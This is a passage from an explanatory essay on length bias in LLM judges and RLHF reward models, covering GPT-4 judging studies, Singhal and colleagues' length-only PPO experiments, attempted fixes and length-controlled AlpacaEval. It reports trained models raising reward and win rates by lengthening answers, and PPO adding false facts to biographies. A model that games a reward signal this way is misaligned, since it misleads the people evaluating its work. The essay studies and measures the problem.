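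GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large enough. The pattern was smooth for the Hawaii post and the email, but for the smartphone post the verdicts varied a lot when the answers were of similar length. Because the relationship changed from prompt to prompt, Saito and colleagues thought it would be hard to correct for length afterwards.

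The researchers did not claim to have shown bias at this point, because Vicuna's longer answers might have been better and they had no ground truth to check against. Their prompts make this quite plausible. All were creative writing, partly because answers in other categories varied too little in length, and a travel post arguably should be full of detail. In the paper's example, GPT-4 justified choosing one Hawaii post by citing its greater detail and wider range of experiences, and a person might give the same reason.

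Saito and colleagues then used Anthropic's public comparisons, in which a crowdworker had already picked the more helpful of two conversations. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with the crowdworker when the longer conversation had been picked. Agreement was low when the crowdworker had picked the shorter one, because the models still chose the longer one. Their score is based on the gap between the two agreement rates, and 0 means that the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

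Zero is too strict a standard, though, because another human rater would not score 0 either. The dataset has one human verdict per pair, and crowdworkers often disagree. Suppose people choose the longer answer 62% of the time, as AlpacaFarm's raters did, and otherwise choose at random. A second person would match the first on 62% of the pairs where the first chose the longer answer, and on 38% of the pairs where the first chose the shorter one. The second person would score 0.24, the difference between those rates, despite having the same length preference as everyone else. If people also agree somewhat about quality, the score falls but stays above zero.

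The rate for Anthropic's crowdworkers may differ from 62%, so 0.24 is only a rough guide. It suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than people did, but by much less than 0.328.

Judges' preference for length also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when rating faithfulness and coverage. This preference was strong only when GPT-4 graded one summary at a time.

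### Length as a sign of information

If GPT-4 resists repetition but prefers longer travel posts, it may be responding to the amount of information in an answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, made this into a formula for the quality that a judge $e$ sees in answer $z$ to instruction $x$:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

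$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions against answers it had written itself. Answers pasted three times over, which added length but no information, won less than half of their comparisons. Answers that GPT-4 had padded on request with broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as ordinary answers, and they lost far more often than they won. When the prompts changed only how much the answers should cover, detailed answers did better than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones did better than concise ones.

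Hu and colleagues then wrote a short prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%, and GPT-3.5's win rate from 15.5% to 29.9%, without any further training. A group that saw a similar gain after RLHF could easily have credited the training with an improvement that a few sentences of prompting would also have produced.

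The results fit a judge that rewards content, but the formula explains less than it appears to. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, whether or not it is true or useful. Desirability is defined as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, so any loss that information mass fails to explain can be attributed to low desirability. Because information mass rises with word count, ordinary answers can't show whether the judge responds to information or to length. The evidence against a pure length bias comes from the pasted and rambling answers and does not depend on the formula.

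Longer answers can also contain more information than the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter one, but people chose the shorter one.

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) offers some support from a different task, answering questions from supplied passages. All the passages contained the right answer, and some were more than 300 words long. On two sets of questions, a GPT model favored the long passages 52% and 40% of the time, and a LLaMA model 43.5% and 55.5%. The paper reports no significant preference, likely because only a small part of each passage was relevant to the question, so the extra text gave no advantage.

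### When the added content is wrong

A judge that rewards information has to be able to distinguish true information from false. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers of roughly 100 words. Some were correct, and others contained one deliberate minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number. Because both kinds had the same target length, length can't easily explain a preference for the flawed answer.

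*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarizes this work as finding that human and automatic evaluators consistently rewarded style and fluency and often missed or underrated factual errors. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning, from bias, which is a systematic response to features irrelevant to the task. By these definitions, a missed factual error would count as a judgment error.

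Favoring length and missing mistakes are separate failures, but both raise the win rates of longer answers. A judge that misses mistakes gives credit for every extra sentence that looks informative, so a longer answer earns more undeserved credit even if the judge doesn't favor length itself. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which GPT-4, standing in for a reward model, systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

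### Judges since 2023

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges with both padding and truncation. It appeared in April 2026, but the experiments ran from April to June 2025 and used models of that time. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers. Each pair had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no new facts. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182.

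| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt with rubric, both orders | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
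| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With a plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, and this preference reversed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in nearly every pair.

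Soumik argues from the truncation results that the padding scores "cannot be reduced to length-only effects". The argument holds for Claude and GPT-4o, whose truncation scores show that they don't simply favor short answers, but not for Llama or the Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also choose the complete one every time.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown with headings, bullets and bold text to plain prose. On a subset of 30 pairs, they chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Long chatbot answers often have this formatting, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for lists and headings.

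In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found a flaw in how earlier work used padding. If a researcher pads only the worse of two answers, a judge that dislikes padding keeps choosing the better one and looks unbiased. They therefore padded each answer in turn, on 500 maths and science questions. Both answers to a question reached the correct result, but one was clear and the other was not. In one pair, for example, the worse answer rambled and used slang.

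Padding an answer shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts towards it, by 13 percentage points when it was the worse answer and by 9 points when it was the better one. The corresponding shifts for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o were only +2 and −4 points. The five judges from 2026 were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Padding the worse answer moved their verdicts by no more than 4 points, but padding the better answer shifted them against it by 10 to 19 points.

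Lukassen and colleagues count that penalty as a bias because the prompt tells the judge not to be influenced by length. That label is debatable, since redundant sentences do make an answer worse to read, and the researchers acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than length. Without human judgments of the same pairs, we can't say how large a penalty would be right.

Other recent tests give less reassuring results. Zhou and colleagues started from pairs that people had already judged, had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, and kept the 291 pairs in which a strong verifier model still ranked the answers as people had. They counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

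- GPT-3.5 Turbo: 66.0%
- o4-mini: 30.5%
- DeepSeek-R1: 22.5%
- Kimi K2: 13.0%
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 11.2%

This manipulation overturned more verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 than any of the other 11 in the benchmark. The test is harsher than padding alone because it also shortens the better answer. The shortening may have removed something useful from some answers despite the verifier, and the count includes verdicts that would have changed anyway if the judge had seen the same pair twice. The rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, but this can hardly explain the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

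At the other extreme, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench for all 21 judges in its bias audit, with GPT-4o-mini the highest at 0.010. It warns against generalizing from this result because it used one comparison rubric and one fixed way of measuring differences in length. Its scale also differs from Soumik's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

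Reward models differ even in the direction of the effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems. One based on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Among those four, the gap was widest for a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones.

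### What this says about GPT-4 in 2023

None of these later tests included the GPT-4 of 2023. The closest model tested was GPT-4o, and its near-neutral results are weak evidence about an earlier model, particularly since changing the prompt gave GPT-4o a clear length preference. Conclusions about the 2023 model therefore have to be based mainly on the experiments from that year and on Hu and colleagues' work with GPT-4 Turbo.

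GPT-4 most likely rewarded apparent content, which favored longer answers whenever the added sentences looked relevant. With answers from a single model to a single writing prompt, it chose the longer one almost every time once the difference in length was large. No study measured how much of this preference was bias. GPT-4 usually rejected text that repeated itself or wandered off the subject, so length alone did not determine its choices. But in many cases it chose longer answers where people had chosen shorter ones, and there is good reason to doubt that it reliably checked the facts in the extra text.

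The effect on a benchmark is larger when the two answers are closer in quality. Suppose a large difference in length adds 0.8 to the longer answer's lead in Bradley-Terry score. If the answers are equally good, the longer one's chance of winning rises from 50% to 69%. If the longer answer is much better and would win 95% of the time anyway, its chance rises only to about 98%.

Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges that return a probability instead of written text. Across most of their tests, irrelevant changes such as padding reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. The judges were 2026 models, but their verdicts tended to flip on the same prompts as ordinary language-model judges' verdicts did.

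A length preference therefore had little effect on the ranking of GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA model. It could matter a great deal when comparing a preference-trained model with its own SFT starting point, because the two share a base model and much of their knowledge but can differ widely in answer length, as in AlpacaFarm.

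## How much of the measured gain from RLHF was longer output?

In a paper from October 2023, revised in July 2024, Singhal and colleagues trained LLaMA models with PPO and measured how much of each model's gain in reward over its SFT starting point came with longer answers. On one of their three datasets, almost no gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens (word pieces), and got nearly the same win rates over the SFT model.

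Researchers already knew that RLHF lengthens answers. AlpacaFarm's PPO model wrote more than twice as much as its SFT model, and OpenAI had run a length check in its 2020 work on summarization. But Singhal and colleagues thought most work on RLHF had "overlooked or dismissed" the increases, and that length mattered much more than anyone had documented.

### The models, the data and the judge

Singhal and colleagues ran experiments small enough for a university group to manage. They trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA, which, like QLoRA, adjusts only a small set of added weights, and a PPO run took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs. They started from AlpacaFarm's published SFT model on two of the datasets, and on the third from an SFT model that came with TRL, Hugging Face's training library.

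They chose three public sets of preference pairs, each with a different source for the preferences:

- WebGPT: 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as why adults don't roll out of bed. People chose the better answer.
- Stack: 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
- RLCD: 40,000 pairs on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote under an instruction to be unhelpful, or something similar, counts as the worse.

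For each dataset, they compared models on 500 held-out prompts using a panel of 12 simulated annotators, following AlpacaFarm's scheme. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

PPO made the answers longer on every dataset. Their average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached the limit. The judge preferred the PPO model to the SFT model on 58% of prompts for both WebGPT and Stack, and on 63% for RLCD.

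### Reward gain at equal length

PPO raises the reward model's average score. To find out how much of the rise came with length, Singhal and colleagues took the answers of the SFT model and the PPO model and sorted them into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the SFT answers' average reward from the PPO answers' average. They then averaged these differences, giving each bucket a weight proportional to the number of answers in it:

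$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b^{\mathrm{SFT}} + n_b^{\mathrm{PPO}}}{n}\left(\bar R_b^{\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar R_b^{\mathrm{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $b$ runs over the buckets, the two counts in the numerator are each model's number of answers, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar R$ is an average reward. The result is the non-length reward gain, the part of a reward increase that remains when we compare answers of similar length.

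Suppose the SFT model writes 80 answers of about 90 tokens, with an average reward of 0, and 20 of about 190 tokens, with an average reward of 1. Its overall average is 0.2. After PPO, 20 answers are short and 80 are long, and the average reward has risen by 0.1 in each length bucket. The overall average is now 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The non-length reward gain is 0.1, about 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the 60 answers that moved from the short bucket to the long one.

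| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share | Non-length share with a tripled KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, PPO barely improved the reward of answers at any given length. On WebGPT and RLCD, making an answer 40 tokens longer often raised its reward by more than PPO did among answers of similar length. Tripling the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12, shrank the total gains, but longer output still accounted for most of the increase on both datasets. The 15.1% of the WebGPT gain not attributed to length is doubtful, because it was calculated from a total gain of 0.20 under the higher penalty, while average rewards elsewhere in the paper imply 0.39.

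Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO began, so the model could not gain much more reward by lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues also think technical questions require answers to improve in other ways. The 53.4% figure does not show how much each explanation contributes.

The bucket method has a weakness that more data would not fix, because training changes which answers land in each bucket. On WebGPT, a 200-token answer from the SFT model was unusual, and the question probably called for it. After PPO, the model wrote answers that long to almost any question. The SFT and PPO answers in the 200-token bucket therefore respond to different questions, and the difference in their rewards reflects the questions as well as the training. This could make the estimated non-length gain too high or too low. The SFT model also averaged 100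 tokens and the PPO model 230, so few buckets can have held many answers from both.

The method also attributes an improvement to length if it comes with longer output. One of the paper's WebGPT examples is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrote only its choice, paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then wrote more than a hundred words about the other options. If the SFT model's longer answers were also correct more often than its short ones, a bucket comparison would show no non-length gain from this change, even though the answer went from wrong to right.

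### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues next tested how far length could go without any help from a reward model. They ran PPO with the reward

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

where $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $N$ is a target: 156 for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With the WebGPT target, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 tokens scores 1. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so a 156-token soup recipe would earn full marks as an answer to the question about magnets. Only the KL penalty, which they kept, discouraged the model from writing one.

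They also sampled eight answers per prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest, as a control for length that required no training. The table gives each method's win rate over the SFT model, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
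| Length-only PPO without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Against the SFT model, length-only PPO came within two points of ordinary PPO on every dataset, which is inside the margin of error. When the judge compared the two methods directly, length-only PPO won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack. The reward model therefore did add something beyond length on Stack, the dataset with the largest non-length gain.

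This experiment shows that a reward for length is enough to produce the win rates, but not that ordinary PPO reached them that way. Ordinary PPO could in principle have improved different answers for different reasons. The bucket results make that less likely on WebGPT and RLCD, where most of the reward that PPO gained came with longer answers.

The length-only runs also didn't always stop at the target length. SFT answers on Stack already averaged 203 tokens, right at the target, but training lengthened them to 252. The paper doesn't explain why. The length limit during training, given as 216 tokens for Stack in the main text, may have hidden the overshoot, because an answer cut off there would still score 0.92.

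### Why the longest answer didn't win

If the same model writes nine answers, the longest of the first eight will be longer than the ninth about eight times in nine, so a judge that only counted words would choose it about 89% of the time. The simulated judge chose it 48% of the time on WebGPT, 52% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, though the length limit on Stack probably produced many near-ties.

The length-only PPO answers were shorter than the longest-of-eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD but did better with the judge. So the judge was responding to something besides length, which training for length had improved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that RLHF's learning dynamics may benefit a model even when the reward is this crude, and note that answers of the right length are often more informative.

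The KL penalty plausibly explains part of the benefit. Singhal and colleagues say RLHF relies on two things, a reward model that reflects human preferences and closeness to the starting model. With a length-only reward, adding another sentence of explanation incurs little penalty because the SFT model might well have written it, while adding a string of nonsense incurs a large one. The longest of eight random answers may instead be long because the model rambled or failed to stop.

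The runs without a penalty fit this account on RLCD, where the answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. On WebGPT the win rate fell only three points, and on Stack removing the penalty made almost no difference.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA on AlpacaFarm's data and reward model, using the same kind of simulated judge. Their model beat text-davinci-003 on 48.2% of prompts without the KL penalty and 47.5% with it. They suspect that LoRA limits the model's performance, since it trains only about 0.2% as many parameters as LLaMA has, but they lacked the resources to test this with full fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues also used LoRA, so LoRA can't explain why the penalty mattered on RLCD. A learned reward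 model may give low scores to some bad text that a length formula would score well, which would make the penalty less necessary.

Sun and colleagues also found that win rates could change with little change in length. Answers grew for about 100 training steps and then mostly stopped growing, but win rates fell sharply as the model kept drifting from its starting point. The best models had drifted a moderate distance.

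In summarization, the KL penalty restrained length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on Reddit posts and their summaries. Summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the short summaries had a win rate of 58% and the long ones 42%.

### Where the reward models learned it

Longer answers won more often than shorter ones in all three preference datasets, but not by much. Always picking the longer answer would agree with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models' scores tracked length far more closely. When Singhal and colleagues sampled sets of eight answers and correlated the scores with length within each set, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

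WebGPT has the weakest imbalance and the strongest correlation, so the imbalance alone can't explain the correlation. WebGPT's reward model differs from the others in how little it learned besides length. It predicted the preferred answer in 61.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD, and the length rule alone achieves about half of the WebGPT model's improvement over chance. A correlation measures how closely the score follows length, whatever the size of the effect. If a weak signal about length is nearly all that a reward model has learned, its scores will follow length almost perfectly.

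PPO can greatly amplify a weak reward signal. If a reward model can detect only which of two answers is longer, and longer answers win 55.7% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores under the Bradley-Terry formula is about 0.23. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy for that reward multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 300.

To see how reward models picked up on length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data. For each pair of answers, they averaged the gap between the preferred answer's score and the other's over the last four passes. Most of these averages were near zero, which means the models never learned to tell those answers apart. The pairs that the models confidently got right were overwhelmingly ones in which the longer answer was preferred. In most of the pairs that they confidently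 got wrong, they scored the longer answer above the preferred shorter one.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that length is one of the strongest features these reward models learn. Moving from a LLaMA 7B reward model to a LLaMA-2 13B one improved accuracy only slightly. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Shen and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis the same month. In their account, annotators tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can predict the labels from length without learning what people wanted. This shortcut also works on held-out pairs, so the model can still score well there, but it causes trouble when PPO produces answers unlike those in the data. The correlations they measured on Anthropic's comparisons were much lower, between 0.18 and 0.39 for three reward models, but they pooled answers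 to many different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues.

A correlation also can't show that length itself raises the score, because longer answers differ from shorter ones in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of length by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change its length, then rewrite the result to change it back. Both rewrites contain GPT-4o's incidental edits, such as corrected typos, so comparing them cancels out those edits. By this measure, length had a much smaller effect on scores than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation.

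Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models from 2024, not the ones that Singhal and colleagues had trained, so the 2023 reward models may well have responded more to length itself. Still, the finding weakens any argument that depends only on the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. It matters less for the PPO experiments, because training on the scores made answers longer whatever the cause of the scores, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not predict how a model trained on a reward will behave.

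The link between length and reward also depends on the task. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a refusal is short and usually harmless. The correlation was about −0.3, and PPO with that model alone didn't lengthen the answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning gave clearly lower scores to longer answers. For general helpfulness, the positive link persists in recent models. *One Bias After Another* found correlations of 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one of the same size from Skywork.

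### Attempts to get the gain without the length

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways to hold down answer length during PPO. They tripled the KL penalty. They gave answers a bonus for being shorter than the SFT model's average and a penalty for being longer. They dropped answers more than 24 tokens above that average from training. They also rescaled the rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, which other researchers had recommended for stabilizing PPO.

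None of these changes brought answers back to SFT length, and all of them ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO. Runs with the length penalty failed outright on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward never rose, and runs that dropped long answers failed on Stack and RLCD.

The effect on win rate varied by dataset. On RLCD, every method that worked lost to ordinary PPO, winning between 41% and 44% of direct comparisons. On WebGPT, three quite different methods roughly tied with ordinary PPO at about half the length. Ordinary PPO's answers averaged 230 tokens. Rescaling the rewards cut the average to 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons, dropping long answers gave 127 tokens and 48%, and length-only PPO gave 118 tokens and 48%. The extra hundred or so tokens in ordinary PPO's answers apparently did almost nothing to improve its win rate on WebGPT, though they did raise the reward.

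Changing the preference data worked better. Singhal and colleagues balanced it by discarding pairs in each band of length differences until the longer answer had won as often as the shorter one. On Stack this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 70% to 61.9%. The PPO model trained with this reward model wrote shorter answers than even the SFT model, and it beat ordinary PPO in 57% of the judge's comparisons. The reward model probably lost some of its accuracy because length no longer helped it predict which answer had won.

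Balancing failed on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, so the researchers didn't use it for PPO. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although length no longer predicted the label. That suggests the RLCD scores depended on something that longer answers tend to contain, which fits Reber and colleagues' warning about correlations. The PPO model trained with the balanced RLCD reward model wrote 82 tokens on average and won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

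Another change taught the reward model to care about relevance. Singhal and colleagues added 25% more pairs, in which a losing answer to one question counts as better than a winning answer to a different question. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. The results after PPO were less consistent:

- On Stack the model still wrote 256 tokens and beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time.
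- On WebGPT it roughly tied, at 49%.
- On RLCD its answers were longer than ordinary PPO's, at 112 tokens, and it won only 44%.

They also removed the pairs with the most extreme confidence scores, suspecting that a few easy examples had taught the models to favor length. This lowered accuracy in every case and did not improve the win rate.

The Stack result with balanced data is the best evidence in the paper that RLHF on a small open model could do more than lengthen answers, but it comes from a single dataset. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), later work found that length balancing reduces accuracy in general and more than doubles errors on prompts where people want the longer answer.

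### Were the longer answers better?

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to larger closed models. They mention Llama 2, for which Meta collected a large preference dataset and developed a more sophisticated RLHF process. Their own setup, a 7B LLaMA model with public preference data and AlpacaFarm's judge, resembles what many academic groups were using in 2023, so the results apply more directly to open reproductions than to ChatGPT.

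The lack of human raters is a more serious limitation. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators tended to choose the longer answer, and the reward models also tended to score longer answers higher. If ordinary PPO and length-only PPO both made answers look more thorough without making them more useful, a judge that favors thorough-looking answers would give both methods similar gains, as the experiment found. The longest-of-eight control rules out a judge that only counts words, but the judge could still have rewarded the appearance of content, as GPT-4 seems to have done in 2023.

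The experiments show that a win rate of about 58% over an SFT model was poor evidence that a reward model had learned what people value, because a formula that didn't use the question at all got a similar result. A group that reported such a gain without controlling for length had not shown that its preference data or reward model did more than make answers longer. The answers may still have been better, and Singhal and colleagues say explicitly that their length-only results don't prove the preference judgments wrong.

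Sun and colleagues ran one of the few checks that didn't depend on a judge's preferences. They had several models write biographies of 183 people and scored them with FActScore, which splits a text into individual facts and uses ChatGPT with retrieved documents to check each one. AlpacaFarm's SFT model averaged 121 tokens and 19.3 facts per biography, with 39.7% of the facts correct. Its PPO model averaged 248 tokens and 37.1 facts, with 34.5% correct. PPO therefore added about five correct facts and 13 false ones to each biography. Sun and colleagues' own PPO model without a KL penalty did somewhat better, averaging 218 tokens with about 13 correct facts and 21 false ones, compared with the SFT model's 8 and 12.

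## Can length be separated from quality, in scoring or in training?

Sun and colleagues could count correct facts because biographies consist mostly of checkable statements. Most chatbot prompts ask for something else, such as advice or an email, so research groups kept using automatic judges and looked for ways to remove the effect of length. Some corrected the judge's scores afterwards, and others changed the training so that it didn't favor longer answers. The corrected scores agree with human votes somewhat better than raw win rates do, though they still reward other surface features. The changes to training usually shorten answers, but recent experiments found that some of them made the model worse in other ways.

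### How far a prompt could move AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), by some of the researchers behind AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, measured the problem by running six models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with three different prompts. One was the ordinary prompt, one asked for as much detail as possible, and one asked the model to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the version used, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the comparison model. The table gives each raw win rate beside the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

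| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
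| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% with the ordinary prompt because it is being compared with itself. Adding one sentence to the prompt lowered its score to 22.9% or raised it to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored almost the same with the same prompt, but Claude scored 24.4% with the detailed prompt, against 15.8% for GPT-4 with the ordinary one. A leaderboard reader would have taken that for a large difference between the models.

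Some of the 41-point range reflects real differences in quality. A model told to be concise may drop something the user needed, and the judge would then be right to mark it down.

### The regression, term by term

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, the comparison model $b$ and an instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $z_m$ is

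$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\left(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)\right)}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula.

The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the lead that model $m$ has over the comparison model whatever the question and the length.

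The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the standard deviation of such differences, so 1 means one standard deviation longer. Then tanh squeezes this value to between −1 and 1. One standard deviation becomes 0.76 and two become 0.96, so the second adds much less than the first. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much the judge's preference changes with length for this model.

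In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the comparison model, and the $\psi$ coefficients set how strongly that difficulty affects the result. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be much better at coding than at other tasks, which would make it harder to beat on coding questions.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all the instructions:

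$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)\right]$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of −0.8 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than those of the comparison model, GPT-4 Turbo. Its length term is then 0.76. If we ignore the instruction term, the sum is −0.04, which gives a raw win rate of about 49%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.8 and the win rate is about 31%.

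The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if model A scores 31% against model B, then B scores 69% against A. The group estimated each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models, and then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore does not change the existing scores.

Each model has its own regression, so the length coefficient comes from comparing questions where that model wrote long answers with questions where it wrote short ones. If a model's answers were always longer than GPT-4 Turbo's by nearly the same amount, its length term would be nearly constant and could not be separated from the model term. Also, if a model writes its longest answers to the questions it handles best, some of that skill will be attributed to length. The difficulty term removes only the part of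 that skill that the model shares with others.

### What the correction changed

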